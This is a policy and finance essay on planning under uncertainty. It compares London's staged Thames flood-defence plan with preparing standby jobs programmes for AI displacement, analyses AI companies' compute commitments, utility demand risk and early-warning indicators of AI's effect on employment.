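In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began to plan for what would follow the Thames Barrier. It did not want to spend billions on a replacement that London might not need for a century, or to start one too late. The government approved the agency's plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. The agency based the plan on a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also checked that its options could cope with a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres.

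For the first decades, the agency would maintain and improve the existing defences. In 2050 it would choose the long-term option, such as a modified barrier or a new one downstream, and have it working by 2070. Meanwhile, councils would keep riverside land free for higher defences and a possible new barrier. Buying the land back later would cost much more. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and fully reviews the plan about every ten years.

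The first full review led to a revised plan in 2023. The agency now wants the defences upstream of the barrier raised by 2050 instead of 2065. Higher walls would let it close the barrier less often, which would reduce wear and leave more time for maintenance. The agency also moved the deadline for choosing a long-term option from 2050 to 2040, but still wants that option ready by 2070. That allows 30 years for the work instead of 20, and the first barrier took about 30.

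People planning for AI can copy the structure of this plan but not its pace. Sea level changes by millimetres a year, while the AI Futures group moved its forecast dates by about four years in one revision. Sarma and colleagues warn that even yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities appear in the late 2020s. Governments can also influence how employers use AI, whereas London can't influence the sea. Leicht and Ball argue in *Betting On Humans* that policy choices made now will do much to determine what happens to work.

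### Doing the slow, cheap steps first

Planners can shorten a lead time years before anyone decides to build, for example by keeping land free for a barrier. Power planners in the US Northwest did this systematically. Congress created the Northwest Power Planning Council in 1980, when the region's nuclear programme was already in trouble. The council's 1983 plan replaced a single demand forecast with a range and treated future power stations as options.

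Choosing a site for a power station, getting licences and designing the plant can take years but cost a small fraction of the total, most of which goes on construction. A utility that has finished these steps can wait for better evidence before it starts building, and will then have only the construction time left to wait. This is why Bonneville later paid for these steps separately.

The earlier tables, based on the illustrative distribution, give a rough value for finishing the early steps now. If a year's delay costs three times as much as a year's upkeep of a finished but idle programme, a ministry that waits for displacement before starting can expect to lose 8.4 years' upkeep with a four-year lead time and 4.4 with a two-year lead time. If finishing the early steps now would halve the lead time from four years to two, it is worth spending up to about four years' upkeep on them, including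 the cost of keeping them current. This slightly overstates their value, because displacement could come before the steps are finished.

For a jobs programme, the cheap steps include drafting the law, agreeing who qualifies, arranging for tax and benefit offices to share data, and running a trial with a few thousand people. British officials already had a draft bill for a flu pandemic when COVID-19 arrived. They drew on it for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020.

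Benefit software is slow and expensive to replace, so a government with an outdated system can't do most of the work cheaply. It has to decide whether to replace the system now.

### Three groups of jobs policies

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Paul Krugman, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". The statement gives no specific measures or dates, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. One way to fill that gap is to sort proposals into measures to adopt now, put on standby or leave until later.

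The measures to adopt now are those that would be useful even without AI displacement, or that take so long to put in place that waiting would rule them out. Better data is the easiest case. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan set up a research hub to study AI's effects on the workforce and plan for different levels of impact. In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Modern payment systems are another case, since they help in an ordinary recession and, as AI Frontiers points out, later and more ambitious programmes would run on them. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues more generally that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

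Some slow measures may need to start now on a small scale. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want governments to begin experimenting with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the economy's assets, because spreading ownership widely would take decades. That long lead time is a good argument for a pilot, but not for a full programme.

Standby suits measures that would help only if workers are displaced and that cost little to keep ready. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) recommends emergency spending powers that legislators authorise in advance and that take effect when job losses cross a set level. The recommendation comes from 26 crisis games played by former officials, business leaders and researchers, who repeatedly warned that job losses could outpace existing programmes. The games show what informed people fear and which powers they felt they lacked, but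 not how likely such a crisis is. Extending American wage insurance beyond workers who lose their jobs to trade could also be a standby measure, because Congress could pass the law now and fund it later.

Britain seems to be moving toward preparing for large job losses before they happen. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called a contingency plan for such losses his main priority while saying there is no reason for alarm now, according to Polish Express' *Bezprecedensowa utrata miejsc pracy z powodu AI*. In April the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, listed a forthcoming paper by Carsten Jung, *A pandemic preparedness approach to AI labour market disruption*. In pandemic planning, governments write the rules, hold exercises and sign supply contracts before an outbreak. The equivalent for jobs would be a drafted law, a tested payment system and agreements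 with training providers.

Standby is also a partial answer to the "timing trap" that IPPR's Roa Powell describes in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (2026). In this trap, a government can't realistically make major spending changes before the large effects arrive, and afterwards it will be too late. Passing a law that spends nothing yet is politically easier than funding a programme. A government could even pass IPPR's proposed levy for retraining and worker support at a rate of zero, and raise the rate if it needed the money.

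The measures to leave until later are those that are expensive or hard to reverse, or whose best form depends on what happens. For example, if a few AI companies take most of the profits, Powell would consider taxing them specifically, but if the gains spread to every company that uses AI, she would raise corporation tax instead. Officials can draft both taxes now and choose between them when they see where the profits go.

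The case for holding off on expensive measures is currently strong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. That is a reason not to pay for mass retraining this year, but not a reason to delay drafting a law, which costs little.

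People disagree about whether to adopt some policies now, prepare them or leave them. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, want governments to start changing taxes and subsidies now, so that firms gain more from making workers productive than from automating their jobs. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* also wants a safety net set up in advance, but opposes holding back the technology because its benefits will probably be enormous. More forecasting won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether governments should steer automation at all.

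It is also hard to say whether a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level, should be introduced now or only prepared. The Google DeepMind paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 measures, using several AI agents to evaluate them automatically, and makes this tax the anchor of a phased "least regret" strategy. Unlike a standby programme, the tax raises payments automatically when earnings fall, so nobody has to declare an emergency. But it costs money from the first day, because many people have low incomes for reasons unrelated to AI. A government that wants to help them anyway should introduce it now, while one that wants it only as insurance against AI might do better to prepare it and wait.

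### Testing the list with Britain's scenarios

A planner can check such a list against the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the office wrote partly for this purpose. Its five scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. The scenario names and job effects in the table come from the office. The last two columns are rough judgements about two policies from the list above.

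| Scenario | AI progress | Jobs | Standby benefit | Tax on AI companies' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Losses in certain sectors | Lightly used | Raises little, but little is needed |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable losses | Needed | Raises little, as gains are spread widely |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Many new roles, labour market adapts | Mostly idle | Could raise money, but little is needed |
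| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread losses | Needed, possibly too small | Fails, as profits largely go overseas |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | Widespread losses | Needed, probably too small | Depends on reaching a few dominant firms |

The standby benefit is useful in four of the five scenarios, though in two of them it might be too small. Like the results from the 18 futures, this supports designing the benefit so that it can expand. The tax does worst in the scenarios where people need the money most, so Britain would need another source of funds, such as the government-backed wealth funds that Powell proposes, which could own shares in foreign AI companies.

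Slower AI progress also doesn't guarantee fewer job losses. In the Open Frontier scenario, progress slows but job losses are still considerable. In Augmented Growth, progress continues and the labour market adapts. A ministry that activated its benefit when AI reached a certain capability could therefore act too late, or not at all, in the first scenario and unnecessarily in the second.

The scenarios stop in 2030, which limits their use for testing measures with long lead times. A payment system with a four-year lead time, started at the end of 2026, would be ready only at the end of 2030, too late to help anyone in any of the five scenarios. Officials would have to extend the scenarios into the mid-2030s to test it. The office also gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so officials can't use them in the readiness rule, but they can use them as the futures in a regret table.

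### When standby programmes decay

The most serious objection to the middle group is that governments don't look after things they aren't using. In 2006 California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and emergency medical supplies for a pandemic, including ventilators and masks. In 2011, short of money after the financial crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain them. This saved at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of the original spending. Much of the equipment was gone when COVID-19 arrived.

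Power planners had the same difficulty. Utilities in the US Northwest preserved two partly built nuclear reactors for more than a decade in case demand recovered, then cancelled them in 1994. The United States also has a standby programme for unemployment, Extended Benefits, which has been permanent law since 1970 and adds weeks of payments when a state's unemployment rises far enough. Since Congress tightened its conditions in 1981, the programme has often started too late or not at all, so Congress has passed temporary programmes in recessions instead.

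If a standby programme has a 5% chance each year of losing its funding, staff or legal basis, its chance of surviving is 77% over five years and 60% over ten. At 10% a year, the ten-year figure is 35%. A ministry that expects displacement in the late 2030s should therefore value a programme built today at perhaps half of what it would be worth if it were certain to last. Unless the programme has another use in the meantime, the ministry may do better to spend less now and rebuild later.

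Regular use is the best way to keep a payment system working, as Germany's short-time work scheme showed in 2008. A government can attach a benefit for workers affected by AI to an existing benefit, so that the same staff and software handle ordinary claims every week. Where that isn't possible, a yearly trial with real payments would at least show whether the system still works, and the law could set aside money for the trial.

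## Committing to compute before demand is known

An AI company has to choose how much compute to reserve a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have, because suppliers won't set aside chips and power unless somebody promises to pay. A ministry can prepare more cheaply, by drafting a benefit law without bringing it into force.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described this problem in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why Amodei wasn't buying all the compute he could get, given that he expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within one to three years.

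Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon revenue would follow, which could take one or two years, or at a stretch five. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion annualised at the start of 2026. Reserving and building a data centre takes a year or two, so he already had to decide how much compute to have at the end of 2027. If growth continued at that rate, revenue would be $1 trillion a year by that point. But if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that would prevent bankruptcy. He said the company would also be ruined if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

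### How lead time multiplies a forecasting error

Two forecasts that differ only in their growth rate move further apart for as long as the buyer has to look ahead:

**ratio between the forecasts = (faster growth ÷ slower growth)^(lead time in years)**

The table starts from annualised revenue of $10 billion.

| Lead time | Revenue at 10 times a year | Revenue at 5 times a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
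| 6 months | $32 billion | $22 billion | 1.4 |
| 1 year | $100 billion | $50 billion | 2 |
| 18 months | $316 billion | $112 billion | 2.8 |
| 2 years | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | 4 |

A buyer who could get capacity in six months would hardly need to settle the argument about growth.

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of the business, in which $100 billion a year of compute supports $150 billion of revenue and half of that compute is used to train new models. The next table applies those proportions to the two growth rates to show the annual profit or loss.

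| Company buys enough for | Growth turns out to be | One-year lead time | Two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 10 times | +$33 billion | +$333 billion |
| 10 times a year | 5 times | −$17 billion | −$417 billion |
| 5 times a year | Either | +$17 billion | +$83 billion |

With either lead time, the larger purchase pays off on average only if the chance of tenfold growth is above two in three. But the longer lead time raises the loss if that growth doesn't come from $17 billion to $417 billion. Investors might cover the smaller loss for a fast-growing company, but nobody would cover the larger one. The readiness rule doesn't account for this because it compares average costs, and a bankrupt company can't use profits from good years to offset the loss.

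The model leaves out two arguments for buying more compute. A company can use spare chips to train better models, and a rival that bought more may take its customers. Patel pressed the second point, and Amodei answered that the rival might go bankrupt first. He had chosen to buy enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, knowing it wouldn't cover a tenfold rise in revenue every year.

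### What happened at Anthropic

Demand exceeded even the faster forecast. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have produced about $68 billion by then.

Anthropic usually books most of its compute capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but the capacity it had booked ran out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it told investors cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating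 loss of $567 million.

In February, Amodei told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. The third quarter shows a limit to this, because a company that underestimates demand and then insists on serving it has to pay whatever spare capacity costs at the time. Short-term compute wasn't the only cause of that quarter's loss, though. Without a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching donations, Anthropic would have made a profit.

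Growth has since slowed. Anthropic added $10 billion in October, a 14% rise in a month. Over a year, that pace would mean about fivefold growth, the slower of Amodei's two rates. Starting from $81 billion, fivefold and tenfold growth differ by about $400 billion after one year, so the next decision about compute is harder than the one he described.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments became public in stages as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market, and news reports often mix figures from different drafts.

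| Date in 2026 | Document | Total commitments | Of which before the end of 2030 | Of which in the year to September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Confidential draft, as Reuters reported it | At least $518 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| 26 October | First public filing | Left blank | Left blank | Left blank |
| 2 November | Amended filing | $895.4 billion | $447.5 billion | $69.8 billion |
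| 10 November | Second amended filing | $900.9 billion | $451.6 billion | $70.7 billion |

The final prospectus, from the share sale of 18 November, has the same totals as the filing of 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The total nearly doubled in the six weeks after the September figure, partly because that figure covered about a decade and the later ones run to 2045, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) points out. Anthropic had also signed new contracts. For the filing that left the total blank, journalists added up the separate deals and got totals from $542 billion to $807 billion, depending on what they counted.

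Reuters reported in September that about 80% of Anthropic's commitments either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. In the filing of 2 November, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments is under contracts that can be ended or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. The remaining 76% is roughly in line with the Reuters figure. In the final prospectus, minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $278.5 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. It also owes about $161.2 billion in rent on equipment from the chip company Broadcom.

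These are take-or-pay contracts, but the payments start only when the supplier delivers, as Sean (2026) stresses for the three cloud companies in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The buyer therefore doesn't pay for a data centre that is late, but it must pay for one delivered on time even if it has too few customers. Most of its customers have made no commitment in return, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

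The yearly commitments are much smaller than the total, which sounds like the ruinous bet Amodei warned against. After September 2027 they average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualised revenue would have to rise by about 45% from its October level to cover that, and by more to cover staff and sales partners as well. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised more than $100 billion from investors. A single slow year would hurt but probably wouldn't bankrupt it, while several would be more dangerous, especially since the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of deals without fixed amounts, according to *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* in Mint.

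### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI made larger commitments on less revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when annualised revenue was around $20 billion. By February 2026 the company was telling investors about $600 billion by 2030. The second figure is lower partly because it covers fewer years, but it also suggests that much of the first was never firm. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year, a 40% rise in under three months, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Amodei had complained to Patel that some rivals "don't really understand the risks they're taking", though he named nobody and has an interest in the comparison.

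Microsoft made the opposite mistake and committed to too little capacity. In early 2025 it slowed or paused several data centre projects. That October its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company had expected to catch up with demand but hadn't, and that it would be short of capacity until at least mid-2026. It rented computing power from smaller companies to fill part of the gap. Microsoft earned about $100 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year, so it can absorb the lost sales or profit from misjudging demand by a year. If it has too much capacity, it can also move idle chips to its own products or to other customers.

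Customer contracts protect a cloud company from weak demand less than they appear to. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that customers had contracted to pay it in future. A cloud company that builds capacity to meet contracts like these is relying on an AI company's demand forecast, and it bears the risk if the AI company can't pay.

### Committing in stages

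The usual response to uncertain demand is to commit in stages, deciding before each one whether to continue. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would fund compute this way. Few would pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so investors would pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earned, and then decide whether to pay for another.

Longer lead times slow the growth of compute because investors have to wait for each expansion to open before they can learn from it. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If each tenfold expansion also adds about a year of lead time, the date moves to around 2035. This slowdown applies to a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought the largest training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a bigger share of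 their chips.

Epoch AI also gave reasons to doubt the estimate. Investors might not need to wait for a product if they could use better tests to predict what a model would earn. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments could pay for an emergency programme, and robots might one day speed up construction. The extra lead time per step could be half as long as assumed. Epoch AI still expected some slowdown.

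Events since then have gone against the idea that investors wait for results. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the end of September 2026, long before most of that capacity will open. But the argument also rests on long physical lead times, and those have not shortened.

Anthropic still commits to some of its compute in stages. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity. It secures the buildings early and delays ordering chips until it knows better what it needs. This settles the slow part of the project while leaving most of the money uncommitted, because buildings and cooling make up only about a third of the cost of an AI data centre.

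Anthropic's other flexible deal is with SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and rents out its Nvidia chips. The contract could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion by 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing capacity. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Once those periods end, Anthropic could leave if demand fell short, paying about $9 billion for the notice period.

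But SpaceX can cancel too. In November its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it would be willing to take the capacity back, although he expected the reverse. Ninety days' notice is far too short for a buyer that normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Almost all of the $213.8 billion in conditional contracts falls after September 2027, so replacement capacity may not arrive in time.

### Borrowing on a supplier's guarantee

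Many of the companies that build for Anthropic are borrowing to do so, and their lenders want to know who pays if Anthropic can't. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for one group of projects. Anthropic announced those projects in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion.

About $34.5 billion of the financing pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom helps to make. A company that exists only for this deal borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee. The guaranteed debt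 is also repaid first, so the guarantee accounts for only some of the difference in rates.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of computing capacity. Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic, and Google has agreed to step in, within limits, if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Lenders had accepted a long lease and a guarantee instead of evidence about returns, which shortens the wait that Epoch AI's earlier argument relied on. Lenders release the money in about 16 instalments as the chips arrive. This protects them from paying for chips that never come, but it doesn't let anyone reconsider if demand weakens halfway.

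Lenders made those loans before the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large American companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November 2026. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) describes steep swings in data centre shares, rising borrowing costs, turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive resigned, and newly elected Democrats who had promised to crack down on data centre construction. Investors who had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October were discussing valuations of $1.2 to 1.3 trillion after the fall.

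Anthropic could still raise money. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as it offered, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, although by 25 November the share price had slipped just below the $83 they paid. Smaller builders are in a weaker position. On 25 October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He has an interest in the matter because he rents out competing capacity, but Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners lost access to finance. About $35 billion of Anthropic's contract with the chip-rental company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a building in time.

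Guarantees seem to be growing in response. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, banks agreed on 26 October to finance another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. Broadcom is liable for up to about $43 billion of that. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that such guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating the risk in the financial system as a whole. Broadcom's income depends on AI companies buying chips, so it would have to pay on its guarantee just when its sales were falling.

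A region expecting a data centre also faces the risk that the project fails because the builder loses its loan, even if demand for AI is as strong as hoped.

### Requests that may not be real

Utilities have to look further ahead than AI companies do. Amodei estimated that the whole industry's compute was growing about threefold a year, while Epoch AI measured 2.2-fold annual growth at OpenAI. Over a five-year wait for a grid connection, compute would grow almost five times as much at the first rate as at the second.

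A utility's main evidence of future demand is the requests it receives, which cost little to make. A developer can ask several utilities for the same power and build where it gets an answer first. This is partly why the queue of requests in Texas is several times the state's record demand. A 2025 Texas law requires large applicants to pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose duplicate requests. But a one-gigawatt campus costs $40 billion or more, so a $100,000 fee won't deter many applicants who only want to hold a place in the queue.

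In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff, a set of prices and conditions, for new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. Those needing more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford it and pay a fee if they pull out. Data centres' requests for power from AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts.

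Some of the missing 17 GW may have been real projects that developers took to states with easier terms. Even so, building for the original 30 GW would have given a utility more than twice the capacity customers were prepared to pay for.

### Georgia Power's 9,985 megawatts

In December 2025 Georgia's Public Service Commission allowed Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, to add 9,985 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centres. That is about as much as nine reactors the size of Vogtle 3.

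The commission's staff had first advised approving only part of the plan, because many of the expected customers hadn't signed contracts. They warned that the plan could add $20 a month or more to a household's bill. Georgia Power answered that large customers would share the fixed costs of the grid. In a settlement with the staff, it agreed to use large customers' payments to hold down household bills by about $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031.

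If the data centres come and stay, each household pays a smaller share of the cost of the lines and power stations that everyone uses, but if they don't, the power stations will still be there in the 2060s, more than three decades after the promise about bills runs out. Georgia has some protection because, since January 2025, its regulators have let the utility set longer contracts and minimum bills for new customers above 100 megawatts. How well that works depends on how long the contracts run and who signs them.

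### Who pays if the demand doesn't come

Suppose a utility that serves a million households builds a 1,000-megawatt power station for $2.5 billion to supply one campus. Repaying the cost takes $250 million a year, and the station will last 40 years. The campus then uses only 40% of the power it reserved, nobody else needs the rest, and regulators let the utility charge its other customers for the cost the campus doesn't cover.

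| What the contract requires | Campus pays each year | Households pay each year | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only for power used | $100 million | $150 million | $150 |
| Payment for at least 85% | $212.5 million | $37.5 million | $37.50 |
| Payment for at least 85%, but the tenant goes bankrupt | Nothing | $250 million | $250 |

The minimum payment removes three-quarters of the households' loss while the contract lasts. But a 12-year contract covers less than a third of the station's life, and when it ends the utility has to find another buyer. A deposit equal to a year's minimum payment would delay the losses in the last row by less than a year. Regulators could also make the utility's shareholders absorb part of the cost, which would give its managers a stronger reason to question the forecast.

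Utilities should also check who signs their contracts. AI companies mostly rent their buildings, so the utility's customer is often a developer or a company that owns only one data centre. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, finds that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun. Anthropic's take-or-pay promises to its suppliers don't protect the utility unless the utility's own contract requires a guarantee from a company that can pay.

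This also limits the value of a voluntary promise. In February, Anthropic said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. But according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, the company is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

If AI demand falls short everywhere, the tenant, the developer and the chip supplier that guaranteed the rent will all be in trouble at once, as the north-western utilities were when they stopped needing Plants 4 and 5. Cash or a bank's letter of credit would still protect the utility, but a guarantee from another company in the AI business might not.

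## Choosing signals that give enough warning

A staged plan saves money only if the planner learns something between stages. A utility can watch how many data centres builders have started, but a labour ministry has to choose among many indicators, most of them noisy. A useful indicator must be reliably measurable, change early enough to leave time to act, and lead to a particular action. Many published indicators of AI's effect on jobs fail the last test because no office has committed to act when they change. A government can turn an indicator into a trigger by agreeing in advance which value will start an action or a review.

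### How early is early enough

Suppose a ministry's only signal is job losses. Officials need six months to find the losses in the data, parliament needs twelve to pass a law, and an agency needs eighteen to build the programme. Help then arrives three years after people began to lose their jobs.

Now suppose the ministry finds an indicator that starts to move a year before the losses do. Officials still need six months to be sure the movement is real, so they gain less than a year of warning:

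**warning time = lead of the indicator − detection lag**

That leaves six months for work that takes thirty, so help arrives two years late. The table shows how the result changes with the indicator's lead and what the ministry has already done.

| Already done | Time from first movement to working help | Signal is the job losses | Signal leads by one year | Signal leads by three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
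| Nothing | 36 months | 3 years late | 2 years late | On time |
| Law passed | 24 months | 2 years late | 1 year late | 1 year early |
| Law passed and programme built | 6 months | 6 months late | 6 months early | 2.5 years early |

Finishing the law and the programme gains the ministry two and a half years, compared with one year from the better indicator. A ministry with limited staff should therefore assign them to preparation before forecasting. If it does neither, it needs an indicator with a three-year lead, or about nine years if it must also replace its payment software. Only measures of what AI can do are likely to give that much warning.

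### Measures of AI capability

Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds that should make governments rethink plans based on advanced AI arriving late: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They also want officials to track the length of tasks that AI can finish alone, scores on tests whose questions stay private, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Private questions help because models often reach the top of a public test within two years of its release, and the answers have sometimes leaked into their training data.

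Capability measures give early warning, but nobody knows how early. Language models reached a passing score on the American bar exam in 2023. A ministry that had started a benefit for displaced lawyers then would have run it for more than three years with hardly anyone to pay. A capability measure is therefore a good reason to revise the arrival distribution or check that a draft law is ready, since both take little effort, but a poor reason to start a programme.

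### Exposure scores

Exposure scores are meant to show which jobs AI could affect. In the most widely used set, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a tool based on a language model could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated in 2023 that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy analysts still rely on those scores, although the scores describe what a 2023 model could do in American jobs. The scores also depend on who rates the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues used both people and a language model. When Yin and co-authors gave the same instructions to three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

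Combining scores helps. Frank and co-authors found that individual scores agreed weakly with one another and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. A weighted combination of five explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations. That is useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but it leaves most of the risk unexplained and doesn't show when unemployment will rise.

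Scores that do include dates get them from an assumption. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* scores 236 occupations in the Bay Area and projects that the number past its moderate-risk threshold will rise from 84 in 2026 to 220 (93.2%) by 2030. Its formula multiplies every occupation's score by the same adoption curve, which rises by only about a fifth over that period on the paper's Bay Area figures. The additional 136 occupations cross the threshold because their scores were already just below it, and a slightly higher threshold would have excluded many of them.

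The same paper lowers the exposure scores of tasks whose descriptions contain words such as "negotiate". It does not lower the score for consulting with clients after a sale to resolve problems, because that description contains none of those words. It ranks judges among the most exposed occupations, although the law reserves judicial decisions for people.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI tools can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, about five times the 2.2% in the computing and technology jobs where adoption is already visible. The paper compares its index to a map of earthquake zones, which marks places at risk without predicting when an earthquake will come.

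A map of exposure to AI can even highlight occupations that are growing. RAND's *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, found that occupations more exposed to AI had faster employment growth between 2005 and 2023. Most of that period came before modern chatbots, so the pattern may not last. Manning and co-authors found that people in exposed jobs also tend to have more savings and more transferable skills, so a ministry that ranked workers by exposure alone would direct much of its help to those who need it least.

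### Adoption by firms

Adoption is closer to the event that matters, because employers can't replace staff with tools they don't use. But it is hard to use as a trigger because surveys measure it in different ways. Some put the share of American workers who use AI near 50%, while PwC's survey found that 14% of workers used generative AI daily. A rule that says "when half of workers use AI" could already be met or still be far off, depending on the survey.

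Newer data sources may be faster than surveys. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) combines weekly records of AI use from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models, with 34.8 million American job advertisements. It estimates each publicly traded company's exposure to AI agents from how its share price moved with total agent use. A ministry could update such a measure every week. But the OpenRouter records cover about 2% of the world's AI use, and share prices reflect investors' guesses about a company as well as what it does.

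Firms can also adopt AI without cutting jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises the result. Workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new roles, but precise estimates put the effect on workers' earnings and hours close to zero. A Danish ministry that had used adoption as its trigger for action would so far have responded to a false alarm.

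### Junior hiring

The strongest sign so far of AI affecting jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

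The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not a fall in employment. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the others. This left employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower relative to the others (89/110 ≈ 81%). Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use AI to assist with tasks.

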